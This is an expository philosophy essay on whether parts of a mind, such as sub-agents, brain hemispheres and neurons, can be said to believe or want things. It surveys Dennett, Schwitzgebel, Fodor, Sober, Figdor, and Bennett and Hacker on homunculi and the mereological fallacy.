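# Can a mind made of smaller minds be explained by what the smaller minds believe and want?

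## What does it mean to attribute a belief to part of a mind?

To attribute a mental state is to say that something has a belief, a desire, an intention or the like. People mostly attribute mental states to whole persons and animals, but they also attribute them to parts of persons. Radiolab's *You v. You* (2022), for example, describes a smoker, Zelda Gamson, for whom the part that wanted to quit could not, for decades, beat the part that refused to let go. Theorists have long talked in the same way. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, Freud divided the mind into ego, id and superego, and cognitive scientists now write of a visual system that infers the shapes of things. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether attributing mental states to parts ever explains what a person does, and about how separate a part must be before it makes sense to attribute mental states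 to it.

The friends' remark about the smoker could mean several things. It may be a figure of speech. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described a man who grinds his cigarettes down the disposal, swearing never again to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is out on the street looking for an open store. Schelling wrote that people sometimes behave "as if they had two selves", but said he didn't mean anything "mysterious or philosophically profound". He was interested in the practical point that tricks that work on other people also work on oneself. An adult with hives, for example, can tie mittens on his own hands at bedtime just as he would on a child's. On this reading, the remark describes one smoker who has both wants.

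Or the friends may be talking about a subsystem, any part of a mind picked out by the job it does. Perhaps some circuit in the smoker's brain produces craving when her nicotine runs low. This claim about machinery could be true even if the circuit had no mental states.

The most ambitious reading treats the part as a sub-agent, with beliefs and aims of its own that explain its contribution to behaviour. On this reading, part of the smoker wants a cigarette, believes that the corner shop is open, and gets her there. People are tempted by this reading because, as Schelling noticed, the weak "flesh" often seems as ingenious as the "spirit" in getting round the spirit's precautions. A circuit that only produced craving would never find the shop. But the smoker herself knows where the shop is, and her knowledge and craving together seems to explain the walk without any inner agent. Anyone who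 seriously means the sub-agent reading needs some evidence that the beliefs and desires she holds as a whole person cannot explain what she does.

A sub-mind is a sub-agent distinct enough from the other parts to count as a mind itself, and a composite mind is a mind that has sub-minds among its parts. Every sub-mind is a sub-agent and every sub-agent is a subsystem, but a subsystem need not be a sub-agent, and a sub-agent need not be a sub-mind.

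### Three accounts of having a belief

Whether part of a mind can believe anything depends on what believing is. In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance uses what its makers designed it to do, which is how almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. As a working rule, Dennett proposes attributing to a system belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing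 a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system came to hold it, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs.

An intentional explanation accounts for a thing's behaviour by what it believes and wants, assuming that it acts more or less rationally on both. Dennett defined a believer as any system for which this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of behaviour, and held that there is nothing more to being a believer.

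Dennett considered the objection that this definition counts everything as a believer. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. He excluded the lectern because this description predicts nothing new. Everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. But imagine Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they do not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, Dennett argued, they have missed a real pattern, one that shows up only when one describes the man as wanting shares and believing that a call will get them. How well the stance works is therefore a matter of fact, even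 though taking it up is a choice.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, added that attributing a belief seems to serve no purpose where one mechanism covers exactly the same range of behaviour, a condition that matters a good deal for parts of a mind. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical account is likely to cover just that range of behaviour. In each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, so attributing beliefs groups together cases that a mechanical account would treat separately.

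Dennett's definition can apply to part of an organism as well as to the whole. A part qualifies if the strategy works on it, which requires the part to have its own behaviour to predict and its own information to predict it from. Dennett conceded that the strategy gives no stable answer about what a whole person believes when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and he concluded that there is no fact of the matter in such cases. A defender of inner agents might reply that the strategy failed because the predictor treated two agents as one.

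Eric Schwitzgebel, another American philosopher, bases his account of belief on tendencies instead of Dennett's predictive success. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he says that having an attitude is mainly a matter of having a profile of dispositions that matches, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, a stereotype for that attitude. The stereotype is the cluster of properties that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of the attitude. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. As *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) points out, such a list can go on indefinitely. His more recent *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* sorts the tendencies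 into behavioural ones, phenomenal ones (tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise) and cognitive ones (tendencies to draw inferences and form intentions). A dispositional explanation explains behaviour by standing tendencies of this kind.

Schwitzgebel and Marley-Payne both describe conflicted people without positing a second believer inside them. For Schwitzgebel, matching a stereotype is a matter of degree. He imagines a manager, Alfred, who owes his career partly to an older colleague. Alfred sincerely tells his wife that he is grateful, but at other moments he feels resentful and embarrassed by the connection. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is kind of grateful, and that once we have described which tendencies he shows in which circumstances, there is nothing more to report. He would describe the smoker the same way. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne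 draws a stricter conclusion from people whose words and actions conflict. He argues that belief is tied to both speech and action, but that only one of these ties can be part of what belief is.

Representational accounts explain attitudes by what produces the tendencies. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version. In 1975 he defined having an attitude as "being in some computational relation to an internal representation" (quoted in Drayson, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*). Philosophers often picture this relation using boxes. To believe that snow is white is to have a representation with that content in one's Belief Box, where it is available for inference and, together with the contents of the Desire Box, for action. To want something is to have a representation of it in the Desire Box.

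The two approaches lead to different conclusions in a case that Schwitzgebel invented. A twenty-second-century brain scanner finds in Andi's Belief Box a sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. If asked, Andi would say that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks she clearly does not believe that giraffes are born six feet tall, whatever the scanner shows. A representationalist can answer that a sentence with so little effect on Andi was never in the Belief Box, since being in the box depends on what a representation does. That answer is fair, but it makes belief depend on tendencies again.

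Dennett separated the question of who believes what from the question of whether there are sentences in the brain. He thought it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour shows a pattern of belief and desire. He treated the existence of a second pattern of roughly the same shape inside the brain as a further empirical hypothesis. He expected some version of it to prove correct, because nobody had imagined another way for a finite brain to handle so many possible thoughts.

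### Four candidates

Dennett was willing to attribute about half a dozen beliefs even to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he thought these beliefs had very little content. The device has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism connected differently would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that some A is too F. If engineers enabled it to see shivering occupants, gave it some knowledge of geography and had it buy fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its states would come to be about something in particular. Dennett saw "no magic moment" in this progression from thermostats to people. The plain thermostat fails Bennett's condition, though, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. It also has almost none of the tendencies on Schwitzgebel's list. Its temperature-dependent state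 might be called a representation, but that state doesn't combine with any others to yield a conclusion.

An edge detector is a similar case, though here the representational account has more support. The vision scientist David Marr proposed that early visual processing turns information about light intensity into information about edges and surfaces. Such a detector carries the content that there is an edge at a particular place. It may even use information that the person lacks, since, as Dennett observed, some levels of the visual system must have access to eye movements and changes in the inner ear of which people know nothing. But it never uses its result as a premise in thinking about anything else, and it has no aims for the result to serve. A scientist who knows the detector's function can predict its output from the design stance, and gains little by adding that it believes there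 is an edge. Its tendencies are also limited to one kind of response.

One hemisphere of a divided brain is a much harder case. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves to control epilepsy. Suppose that afterwards a patient's left hand picks out a spoon because her right hemisphere alone has seen a picture of one, while she says that she saw nothing. (What such patients really do, and under what conditions, has long been disputed.) The intentional stance now has some application, because the hemisphere has its own information and a hand to act with, and predictions based on what it has seen may do better than predictions based on what she says. A representation of the spoon also seems to guide the search, but the representational account does not settle whether the patient has two Belief Boxes or one with a poor connection to speech. On the dispositional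 account, the hemisphere only partly matches the pattern of dispositions expected of a believer, and how good the match is depends on how many departures from that pattern one excuses.

A committee member passes every test for having beliefs. She speaks, acts, infers and feels surprise, and whatever goes on in the heads of believers goes on in hers. She is on the list because she is also part of something larger, which shows that being a part does not by itself prevent a thing from having beliefs. Anyone who denies that hemispheres have beliefs needs a reason that does not also apply to her.

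### Parts without mouths

The dispositional test is the hardest of the three for most parts to pass, because the stereotypes were designed for whole people. The tendencies typical of a belief include saying it, acting on it and feeling surprise when it turns out false. Many parts cannot speak, have no limbs of their own to act with and, as far as anyone knows, have no feelings.

Schwitzgebel allows two kinds of leniency when someone doesn't show every disposition in a stereotype. The first is to excuse a disposition for not showing itself, since dispositions do so only when other things are equal. A man who usually interprets his colleagues charitably still has that disposition when he is asleep or in a foul mood. The second is to set aside a whole group of dispositions in the stereotype. People say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree even though it will never say so, and this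 misleads nobody because no one thinks that dogs can talk.

When we attribute beliefs to a dog, we set aside its inability to speak. We could perhaps do the same for a hemisphere that cannot speak, provided it can still do enough else, such as choose, search and correct a mistake. For the edge detector, we would have to set aside nearly everything that belief normally involves. Attributing beliefs to dogs misleads nobody because people know roughly what dogs can do. That reassurance does not apply well to hemispheres, because people don't know what a hemisphere can do, and this is usually the very point in dispute.

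Consciousness raises a separate difficulty. Schwitzgebel holds that a thing with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer, so on his view one cannot fully credit a part with a belief without taking a position on whether it feels anything. For robots and language models, he proposes the notion of "belief*", which keeps the behavioural and cognitive tendencies of belief but drops the commitment to consciousness. One could honestly say that a hemisphere believes* something, but this would leave open whether the hemisphere is a mind.

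Attributing beliefs to parts of a mind raises a further problem because the parts share a body. Two supposed agents in one smoker have one mouth and one pair of hands between them, so each constantly interferes with the other. The part that wants to quit would refuse the cigarette if the other part didn't interfere, and the part that wants to smoke would accept it if the first part didn't. Such explanations are legitimate in principle, since a disposition can persist even when something blocks it. But if a theorist can blame a rival part whenever a part fails to act on its beliefs, no behaviour counts against the attribution. The smoker's inner agents are then like the lectern, because the theorist can choose their beliefs to fit whatever she does. To avoid this, a theorist needs circumstances in which one part acts without interference from the other, or in which the two receive different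 information. The surgical case seems to supply both.

### Persons, parts and a confusion of terms

Dennett also supplied the standard terms for distinguishing claims about persons from claims about their parts. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he distinguished explanations that deal with what people feel and do from explanations at a "sub-personal level", which deal with the brain and events in the nerves. "She left because she was bored" is a personal explanation because it is about the whole person. Psychologists of the 1960s were already breaking down abilities such as seeing depth into smaller abilities, such as discriminating between inputs, and assigning each to a subsystem.

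Drayson presents the personal/subpersonal distinction as Dennett's defence of attributing mental states to parts. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, corrects this history. He argues that in 1969 Dennett emphatically rejected the idea of subsystems that believe and infer, though he accepted that states and events in the nervous system have content. Dennett accepted inner agents only by 1978, after what Dänzer calls a radical change of mind. The correction also matters because it distinguishes a subsystem from a sub-agent. One can hold that a state in the visual system carries the information that an edge is present and still deny that the visual system believes anything.

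Dänzer also shows that grammar is a bad guide to a statement's level. "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" has a person as its subject but is plainly subpersonal. Dänzer proposes to go by subject matter instead. Roughly, a claim is personal if it is about someone's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is about their parts or internal organisation. So "part of her wants a cigarette" is a personal claim, despite the word "part", when the friends mean it as a figure of speech, and a subpersonal one when they mean a subsystem or a sub-agent.

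This distinction has since been confused with another. Stephen Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), separated beliefs from other states that help cause them. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated, which means that they combine freely with one another to yield new conclusions. Stich called the states that have neither feature subdoxastic, meaning below belief. Marr's early visual states are an example. So are the grammatical rules that, on Noam Chomsky's theory, children must possess to learn a language. Ordinary speakers cannot report these rules or reason from them.

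Drayson explains that Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states was a distinction within subpersonal theory. Stich assigned beliefs to one conscious, well-connected subsystem and subdoxastic states to various special-purpose ones. Later writers kept his distinction but used Dennett's word "subpersonal" for the subdoxastic states. As a result, "subpersonal state" now sometimes means any state that a theory of the parts mentions and sometimes only a state isolated from the conscious subsystem. Drayson points out that the philosopher José Bermúdez shifts between these meanings. Bermúdez describes Fodor's theory as a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, adds that subpersonal states are insulated from conscious self-criticism, and concludes that Fodor cannot account for people's ability to evaluate their own thinking. His two premises are true only in different senses of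 "subpersonal".

The slide is a particular problem for anyone asking about minds within minds. If "subpersonal" means "cut off from inference and awareness", the definition rules out beliefs in any part of a person before anyone has looked at a case. A group of philosophers influenced by Wilfrid Sellars also rules them out, by reserving mental terms for persons and using "subpersonal" for explanations that are not psychological.

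A state can also have one of Stich's two marks of belief, conscious accessibility and inferential integration, without the other. The online essay *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* uses such cases to test whether integration alone could distinguish beliefs from other states, and favours conscious accessibility. Sub-agents, if any exist, would be a different kind of case. A sub-agent's states might combine freely with one another and guide a hand, yet remain inaccessible to anything the patient can report. They would be integrated within that part of the mind but isolated from the rest. Stich's test assumes a single central stock of beliefs from which to measure isolation, and proponents of sub-minds dispute that there is always only one.

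Whether something has a belief is a separate question from whether that belief explains anything. Giving content to the edge detector's states helps explain how people see edges, and this doesn't require saying that the detector believes anything. The committee member certainly believes that the budget is too large, but if her colleagues outvote her, that belief may explain nothing about what the committee decides. Attributing a mental state to a part therefore raises two questions. Does the attribution explain what the whole thinks and does? And when is the part distinct enough from the others to warrant it?

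## Do smaller minds explain a mind, or only repeat the puzzle?

Someone might explain how people see by saying that the eyes send a picture into the head, where something looks at it. Philosophers call this inner viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* describes popular books of the 1920s and 1930s that drew the brain as a set of offices, with little men operating the machinery. The drawings don't explain how the little men see. If each of them needs a picture in his own head and a smaller man to look at it, the smaller man will need the same, and how people see remains unexplained.

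The regress argument against homunculi has four premises:

1. People can see, remember, decide and so on, and these abilities need explaining.
2. The theory explains a person's ability by saying that something inside the person has the same ability.
3. The inner thing's ability needs explaining just as much as the person's did.
4. The theory has only one way of explaining such an ability, which is to put another possessor of it inside.

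The series of inner agents therefore either never ends, which is impossible in a finite head, or ends with an agent whose ability nobody has explained. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but without it a theorist could posit one inner agent and then explain its ability in a different way.

Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that psychologists in particular should worry about repeating the puzzle. Other sciences can assume that people are self-interested, knowledgeable and rational, and leave psychology to explain how such creatures come to exist. A psychologist who also assumes intelligence at some point has no other science to leave that explanation to. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, adds that this objection is about explanation, and so differs from the objection that it makes no sense to say that a part of a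 person sees.

In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) imagined the best-known homunculus in the literature, a little man in the head who keeps a library. When someone intends to tie her shoes, he fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button with those words on it, wheels and levers turn, and her left hand takes hold of the lace. He follows each instruction in turn until he reads the word "end", then puts the book back.

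Fodor defended this story, though it looks like a parody. He said that its explanatory power lay in the instructions, and that the little man was only a "representative pro tem" for psychological faculties that nobody could yet describe. The instructions could be wrong, since people might cross the right end over the left or follow no fixed sequence at all. Fodor also had to answer a regress objection that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had raised in 1949. If every intelligent act needs another intelligent act to guide it, the series never ends. For example, if speaking Latin well required separate instructions, speaking Latin-well well would require more, and so on. Fodor replied that a man who speaks Latin well is doing the same thing as any other Latin speaker, only better, so he doesn't need a second set of instructions.

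The little man still has to read, though, and reading is itself a difficult skill. Fodor's story also includes the start of an answer to this. The librarian might call a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who might have workers under him. Fodor suggested that one of them searches the incoming signals for traces of shoelace and another flexes the fingers of the left hand, though neither can tie a shoe.

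### Little men with smaller jobs

The psychologist Fred Attneave had made the general point in 1961 in *In Defence of Homunculi*. He argued that a regress threatens only if the inner agent has to do everything. Homunculi could even be nested inside each other, provided each did some work that the next one in didn't. The philosopher William Lycan later gave the name "homuncular functionalism" to the theory that grew out of this idea.

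Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, describes, and later rejects, three conditions that the theory sets for explaining a mental ability. The abilities of the parts must differ from the ability they explain, and they must be simpler. The theorist must also break down the parts, and then their parts, in the same way until she reaches things that work without any intelligence. Dennett called this last step discharging the homunculi. He modeled it on a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, overseers and the like, then divides each of their jobs among stupider assistants, and stops when the assistants have so little to do that a machine could replace them.

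When a woman works out 67 × 8 in her head, a planner one level down splits the problem into 60 × 8 and 7 × 8, a rememberer supplies 480 and 56 from the times table, a store holds both numbers, and an adder combines them. None of these can multiply 67 by 8. The planner knows no products, and the rememberer knows only the ones the woman learned at school.

The adder still has an impressive job. It contains two clerks. One adds a single column of digits at a time, starting from the right, without knowing that the sums are part of a multiplication. The other handles the carrying. The first column contains 0 and 6, which make 6. The second contains 8 and 5, which make 13, so the column clerk writes down 3 and hands 1 to his colleague. The third contains 4 and the carried 1, which make 5, so the answer is 536.

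A counter could in turn add 8 and 5 by starting at 8 and moving forward one place at a time until a checker stops it after five moves. At a lower level, a machine can represent numbers as rows of switches. To add two switches, it needs one device that comes on when exactly one of them is on, which gives the digit, and another that comes on when both are on, which gives the carry. A few more equally simple devices handle a carry from the previous column. The theorist has now discharged the last homunculus, because an electrician can explain all these devices with a circuit diagram, without assuming that they know or want anything.

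Presumably few brains do sums in binary, and how people actually multiply is a question for experiments. The exercise only shows that a person could be able to multiply even if none of her parts can. It also shows that we can talk about inner agents without claiming much about them. "The planner decides to split the problem" summarizes what a subsystem does, without implying that the planner has anything like the wide range of tendencies that goes with having beliefs.

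Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, went further in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Dennett's upper-level homunculi have purposes and information, but Minsky's agents have no minds at any level. His main example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on Begin, Add and End; Add switches on Find, Get and Put; and Get switches on further agents for grasping and moving. Builder itself only turns other agents on and off. Minsky called Builder and everything under it an agency, and only the agency as a whole seems to know how to build towers. Despite their name, Minsky's agents are therefore subsystems, not sub-agents. Some of them compete, as when a Wrecker that knocks towers down contends with Builder for control of the child. So a theorist can divide a mind into many parts, including competing ones, without attributing beliefs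 to any of them.

Some critics think it is a cheat to explain clever parts by stupider ones. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until one could walk around inside it, and thought that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, accuses Attneave and Dennett of trying to reduce mental states that are about something to processes that are about nothing. He also argues that nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities, so their jobs could never get simpler. This second argument seems merely to deny Attneave's proposal, since the column clerk plainly has less to do than the adder he works in. The first is more serious. A homuncular functionalist will reply that the ability belongs to the whole organisation and that we shouldn't expect to find it in any single part. That is a good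 answer about arithmetic, where the ability is mostly a matter of getting the right results, but it is less satisfying about what it feels like to see red. Even Figdor, who expects science to explain the mind, says she doesn't know how anyone will explain consciousness.

### What explains this act of seeing, and what seeing is

Many philosophers concluded that homunculi are acceptable as long as they are stupid. In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, Sober (1982) asked why psychology should have this rule when other sciences don't. He borrowed Richard Rorty's example of an animal that digests its food because it has a parasite that can digest. Nobody accuses a biologist who gives this explanation of committing a fallacy.

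Sober first considered two familiar ways an explanation can be empty, and argued that explaining a person by inner agents is empty in neither way. Some explanations can't be true because they use a thing to explain itself. If an organism's fitness simply is its success in reproducing, then its fitness can't explain that success. But inner agents would be distinct from the person they inhabit. Sober pointed out that if surgeons found clever little men connecting someone's senses to his movements, this would explain very well how he avoids walls and keeps up a conversation. Other explanations are true but tell us next to nothing. In a comedy by Molière, a doctor says that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it has some property that puts people to sleep. The claim that there are clever men in people's heads isn't trivial in this way, since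 it is wildly false and has all sorts of surprising consequences.

Sober's own diagnosis depends on the difference between a token and a type. A token is a particular event or state of affairs, such as one man seeing this page now, while a type is a kind of thing, such as seeing. He argued that homunculi as clever as the mind they make up could explain a token but never a type.

Imagine that surgeons open the head of a man called Walter and find a committee of five tiny people, each as intelligent as he is. One watches a screen that shows whatever is in front of his eyes, one keeps the records, and all five vote on what he will do. At noon Walter crosses the road because the watcher saw a bakery, the record-keeper remembered that there was no bread at home, and the committee voted four to one to go in. This is a good explanation. It implies that Walter would have stayed where he was if two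 more members had voted against, and that he will bump into lamp posts if someone drugs the watcher. It also explains how Walter, in particular, can see.

But the committee doesn't help explain what seeing is. The watcher sees too, so seeing must be something he and Walter have in common, and the theory now has another case to cover. Sober makes the same point about the parasite. Once biologists know about it, they still want to know what digestion is, which means finding the laws by which organisms, hosts and parasites alike, get energy from their surroundings.

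This distinction also shows where the regress goes wrong. The explanation of Walter's walk covers only how Walter sees. His watcher may have an ordinary brain, in which case the series stops after one step. Only someone who explains all seeing by inner watchers must explain the watcher's seeing the same way, and is therefore committed to premise 4.

Drayson similarly distinguishes explaining a particular event by earlier events from explaining a thing's capacities by its parts. The two distinctions don't quite match, because Walter's eyesight is a capacity and the committee explains it. The committee doesn't explain the capacity he shares with everyone else who can see.

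Someone who says that a sub-agent, a part of a smoker, wants a cigarette is usually trying to explain why she went out at eleven at night. This leaves wanting itself unexplained, but so does "she wanted a cigarette", so that is no objection. The explanation could be sound even if the part were as clever as the whole person. But Sober defended only the possibility of such explanations. Walter's surgeons can see the committee, while the smoker's friends can only infer a sub-agent from what she says and does.

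### Planets, neurons and fruit flies

Figdor builds on Sober's argument and concludes that the homuncular fallacy isn't a fallacy. She points out that scientists attribute the same activity to wholes and to their parts all the time. For example, a machine lifts boxes because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate.

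The planets are a weaker example than they seem. The spins of a planet's nuclei point in all directions and almost cancel out, and the planet would keep turning even if its nuclei had no spin. So the example shows that a whole and its parts can do the same thing without paradox, but not that the parts' doing it explains anything about the whole. The camshaft is a better example, because the boxes would stay on the floor without it.

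Figdor then gives two reasons why nobody finds rotation mysterious, whatever is rotating. People are familiar with it from spinning tops and ballerinas, and physicists have equations of angular momentum, which they can use to determine whether a thing is rotating even if it doesn't look like the sort of thing that rotates. People are likewise familiar with mental abilities from their own case, and she argues that mathematical psychology is now supplying equations for them.

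One of her examples is the temporal-difference model of learning. It gives each situation a value *V*, which stands for the reward that the learner predicts from that point on. After every step the learner's prediction error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now),

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The learner then corrects *V*(now) by some fraction of δ. Take a dog that hears a bell and immediately gets food worth 1. If the bell's value starts at 0 and the fraction is a half, the value rises to 0.5, then to 0.75, then to 0.875, and the error dwindles as the food stops being a surprise. If a light regularly comes on before the bell, the light acquires value too, even though what follows it directly is only the bell. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who proposed the approach in 1981 on the basis of research on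 animal learning, suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to dogs and people. Twenty years later Suri and Schultz used the model in a simulation of real patterns of neural activity.

Her other main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for quick choices between two options. An experimenter might show students blurred pictures and have them press one key for a house and another for a face. According to the model, evidence builds up unsteadily until it reaches one of two thresholds, and then the student responds. The running total *x* changes from moment to moment by

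d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*,

where *v* is the average drift towards the correct answer, which is greater for clearer pictures, and *s* is the strength of the random noise d*W*. If the thresholds are at an equal distance *a* on either side of the starting point, the probability of a mistake is 1/(1 + e^(2*va*/*s*²)) and the average time to decide is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²). With *v*, *s* and *a* all equal to 1, the student gets about 12 per cent of the pictures wrong and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If *a* goes up to 2, mistakes fall to about 2 per cent but the average time rises to 1.93. Real people make a similar trade. They are slower when an experimenter asks them to be accurate, and they make more mistakes when he asks them to hurry.

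In 2014 Dasgupta and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model to study whether a genetic flaw that also affects humans changes fruit flies' decisions. Nobody could have known beforehand that the model would fit flies. Figdor takes this to show that where the model applies is a matter of fact, so we can find out by experiment which things make decisions, including things nobody would have thought of as deciding. A fly is a whole animal, so the study doesn't show that any part of an animal decides. Her evidence about parts comes mainly from the learning model.

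Even so, a shared equation may not show a shared mental state. Sharing the equations for rotation is roughly enough to show that two things both rotate, because there isn't much more to rotating than the equations describe, but there is more to deciding. The diffusion equation in Ratcliff's model also describes a speck of dust that drifts in a tube until it reaches either end, and the speck hasn't decided anything. The model is about decisions because psychologists interpret *x* as evidence about the picture, and the equation doesn't supply that interpretation. Figdor grants that the words used to interpret an equation may change meaning when it is applied in a new domain. She also rejects using artificial neural networks to settle which things have mental abilities, because nothing intrinsic to a network determines whether it represents a psychological process. The same objection seems to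 apply to her equations.

Figdor could answer that scientists apply the equation only to things that respond to stimuli, and the speck responds to nothing that it could get right or wrong. That rules out the speck, but then the evidence that some neurons are deciding has to come largely from what their activity responds to and what it is for, with the equation as one part of the case. She has a better answer to critics who insist that parts never have the real ability, only something that goes by the same name. If they would say this whatever scientists discovered, their theory can't be refuted.

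A good fit at two levels needn't mean there are two deciders, either. Suppose a woman's choices between houses and faces fit the model, and activity in a certain group of her neurons climbs to a threshold whenever she makes one. The natural conclusion is that the climb is how she makes up her mind, not a separate decision that she then adopts. The model also covers very little of what believers do, since it predicts only which key she presses and when. A group of neurons that fits it might count as weighing evidence in some narrow sense, but that wouldn't make the group a sub-agent.

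Figdor's case against the first two conditions survives these objections. If neurons predict rewards in the same sense that dogs do, this could help explain how dogs do it, and the explanation isn't circular as long as someone also explains how the neurons do it. She accepts that the explanation is incomplete until someone has done this at every level where the ability occurs. But that seems to reinstate the third condition. Neurons would have to predict by means of molecules, and unless the molecules also predict, the explanation ends with parts that lack the ability.

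### Neurons with something to gain

Dennett came to think that he had made the lower levels too stupid. He had originally pictured neurons as obedient clerks at the bottom of the hierarchy, but he withdrew this picture in *Competition in the brain* (2008) and developed the change in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He regretted the word "committee", which suggested a well-run bureaucracy, and some associations of the word "machine". Every circuit in a computer gets the electricity it needs however well it performs, but a neuron, he argued, has to compete with other neurons for energy and raw materials. The neurons that succeed are those that connect effectively and gain influence over what the network does, and he was willing to say that this is what a neuron "wants". He didn't mean that neurons feel anything, since they are cells much like those of yeast or fungi, which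 he didn't consider conscious either.

This doesn't bring back the regress. Dennett said he had merely stopped a finite series at least one step too early. In the 2017 version, the parts with no motives are inside the neuron, among its motor proteins and microtubules, so a theorist can explain the last homunculus through those parts without positing a smaller one.

Two of his former students, Gessell and De Brigard, think the change creates a bigger problem for his view than he realised. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) accepts that neurons are far more than on-off switches. They exchange signals through direct physical links as well as across synapses, release chemicals that affect whole circuits at once, and seem able to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. But if each neuron has aims of its own, the paper argues, an analysis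 that starts with neurons may never match one that starts with people. Someone who starts with memory will divide it into parts that encode information and parts that retrieve it. Someone who starts with neurons might find a network that predicts whether some property P is present, and P might appear nowhere in the analysis of memory. Neuroscientists who record activity in that network while a person remembers something would then not know whether the activity reflected remembering or predicting P.

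One might doubt the first step. The findings about signalling show that neurons are complicated, but complexity alone doesn't show that describing a neuron as wanting something predicts its behaviour better than describing how it works. Dennett's argument from competition is more relevant because it at least identifies what neurons stand to gain.

If neurons do have aims, Dennett could reply that those aims needn't match the jobs of the systems they belong to. Traders in a market want profit and aren't trying to find the price at which supply equals demand, yet economists explain that price by how traders compete. This reply would need a similar account of how neurons that compete for energy and influence come to store a memory or tell a house from a face. Dennett outlined one for emotions, in which the brain harnesses competition among its neurons through an "economy" of chemicals such as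 dopamine and serotonin. Without the details, neurons may want things, but what they want may not help explain why a person remembers her dentist's appointment.

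## Is it a mistake of language to say that a part believes something?

Asking whether a neuron's wants explain anything is worthwhile only if it makes sense to say that a neuron wants something. Some philosophers think it doesn't. They start from a remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or be blind, or to be conscious or unconscious. In 1971 Anthony Kenny used the remark to criticise scientists who say such things about brains, and called their mistake the homunculus fallacy. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker took up the criticism in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They renamed the mistake the mereological fallacy, after the Greek word for "part". They had noticed that neuroscientists would dismiss the idea of a little man in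 the head as childish and then immediately say that the brain knows things.

Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, begin with the meaning of words like "believes", which people learn by learning what sort of behaviour justifies using them. For example, a toddler who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look for it thinks that the cat is under the sofa. Bennett and Hacker deny that they are behaviourists, and they accept that a person can think something without ever showing it. But they hold that it makes no sense to attribute thought to something that couldn't show it, such as a chair or an oyster, because nothing that either did would count as behaving thoughtfully.

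The other premise is that brains don't behave in the relevant way. A prefrontal cortex can't walk over to the sofa, look underneath or seem puzzled when the cat isn't there. Nothing it does counts for or against its believing that the cat is under the sofa. Bennett and Hacker conclude that saying it believes this is senseless rather than false. Saying that it *doesn't* believe this is equally senseless, if one means it as a report about the cortex, just as it would be senseless to call a chair blind because it can't see.

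Bennett and Hacker accept some descriptions of parts, despite what the name "mereological" suggests. They allow that a leg can hurt and a head can itch, but point out that an aeroplane flies and its engines don't. Whether a description fits a part therefore has to be argued case by case, and for belief the reason is behaviour. The philosopher John Searle made the well-known objection that a brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person, and *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises the same doubt. Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is at least part of the human being. This dispute matters less than it seems to, because on either view a brain can't do the things that show belief, such as looking under a sofa.

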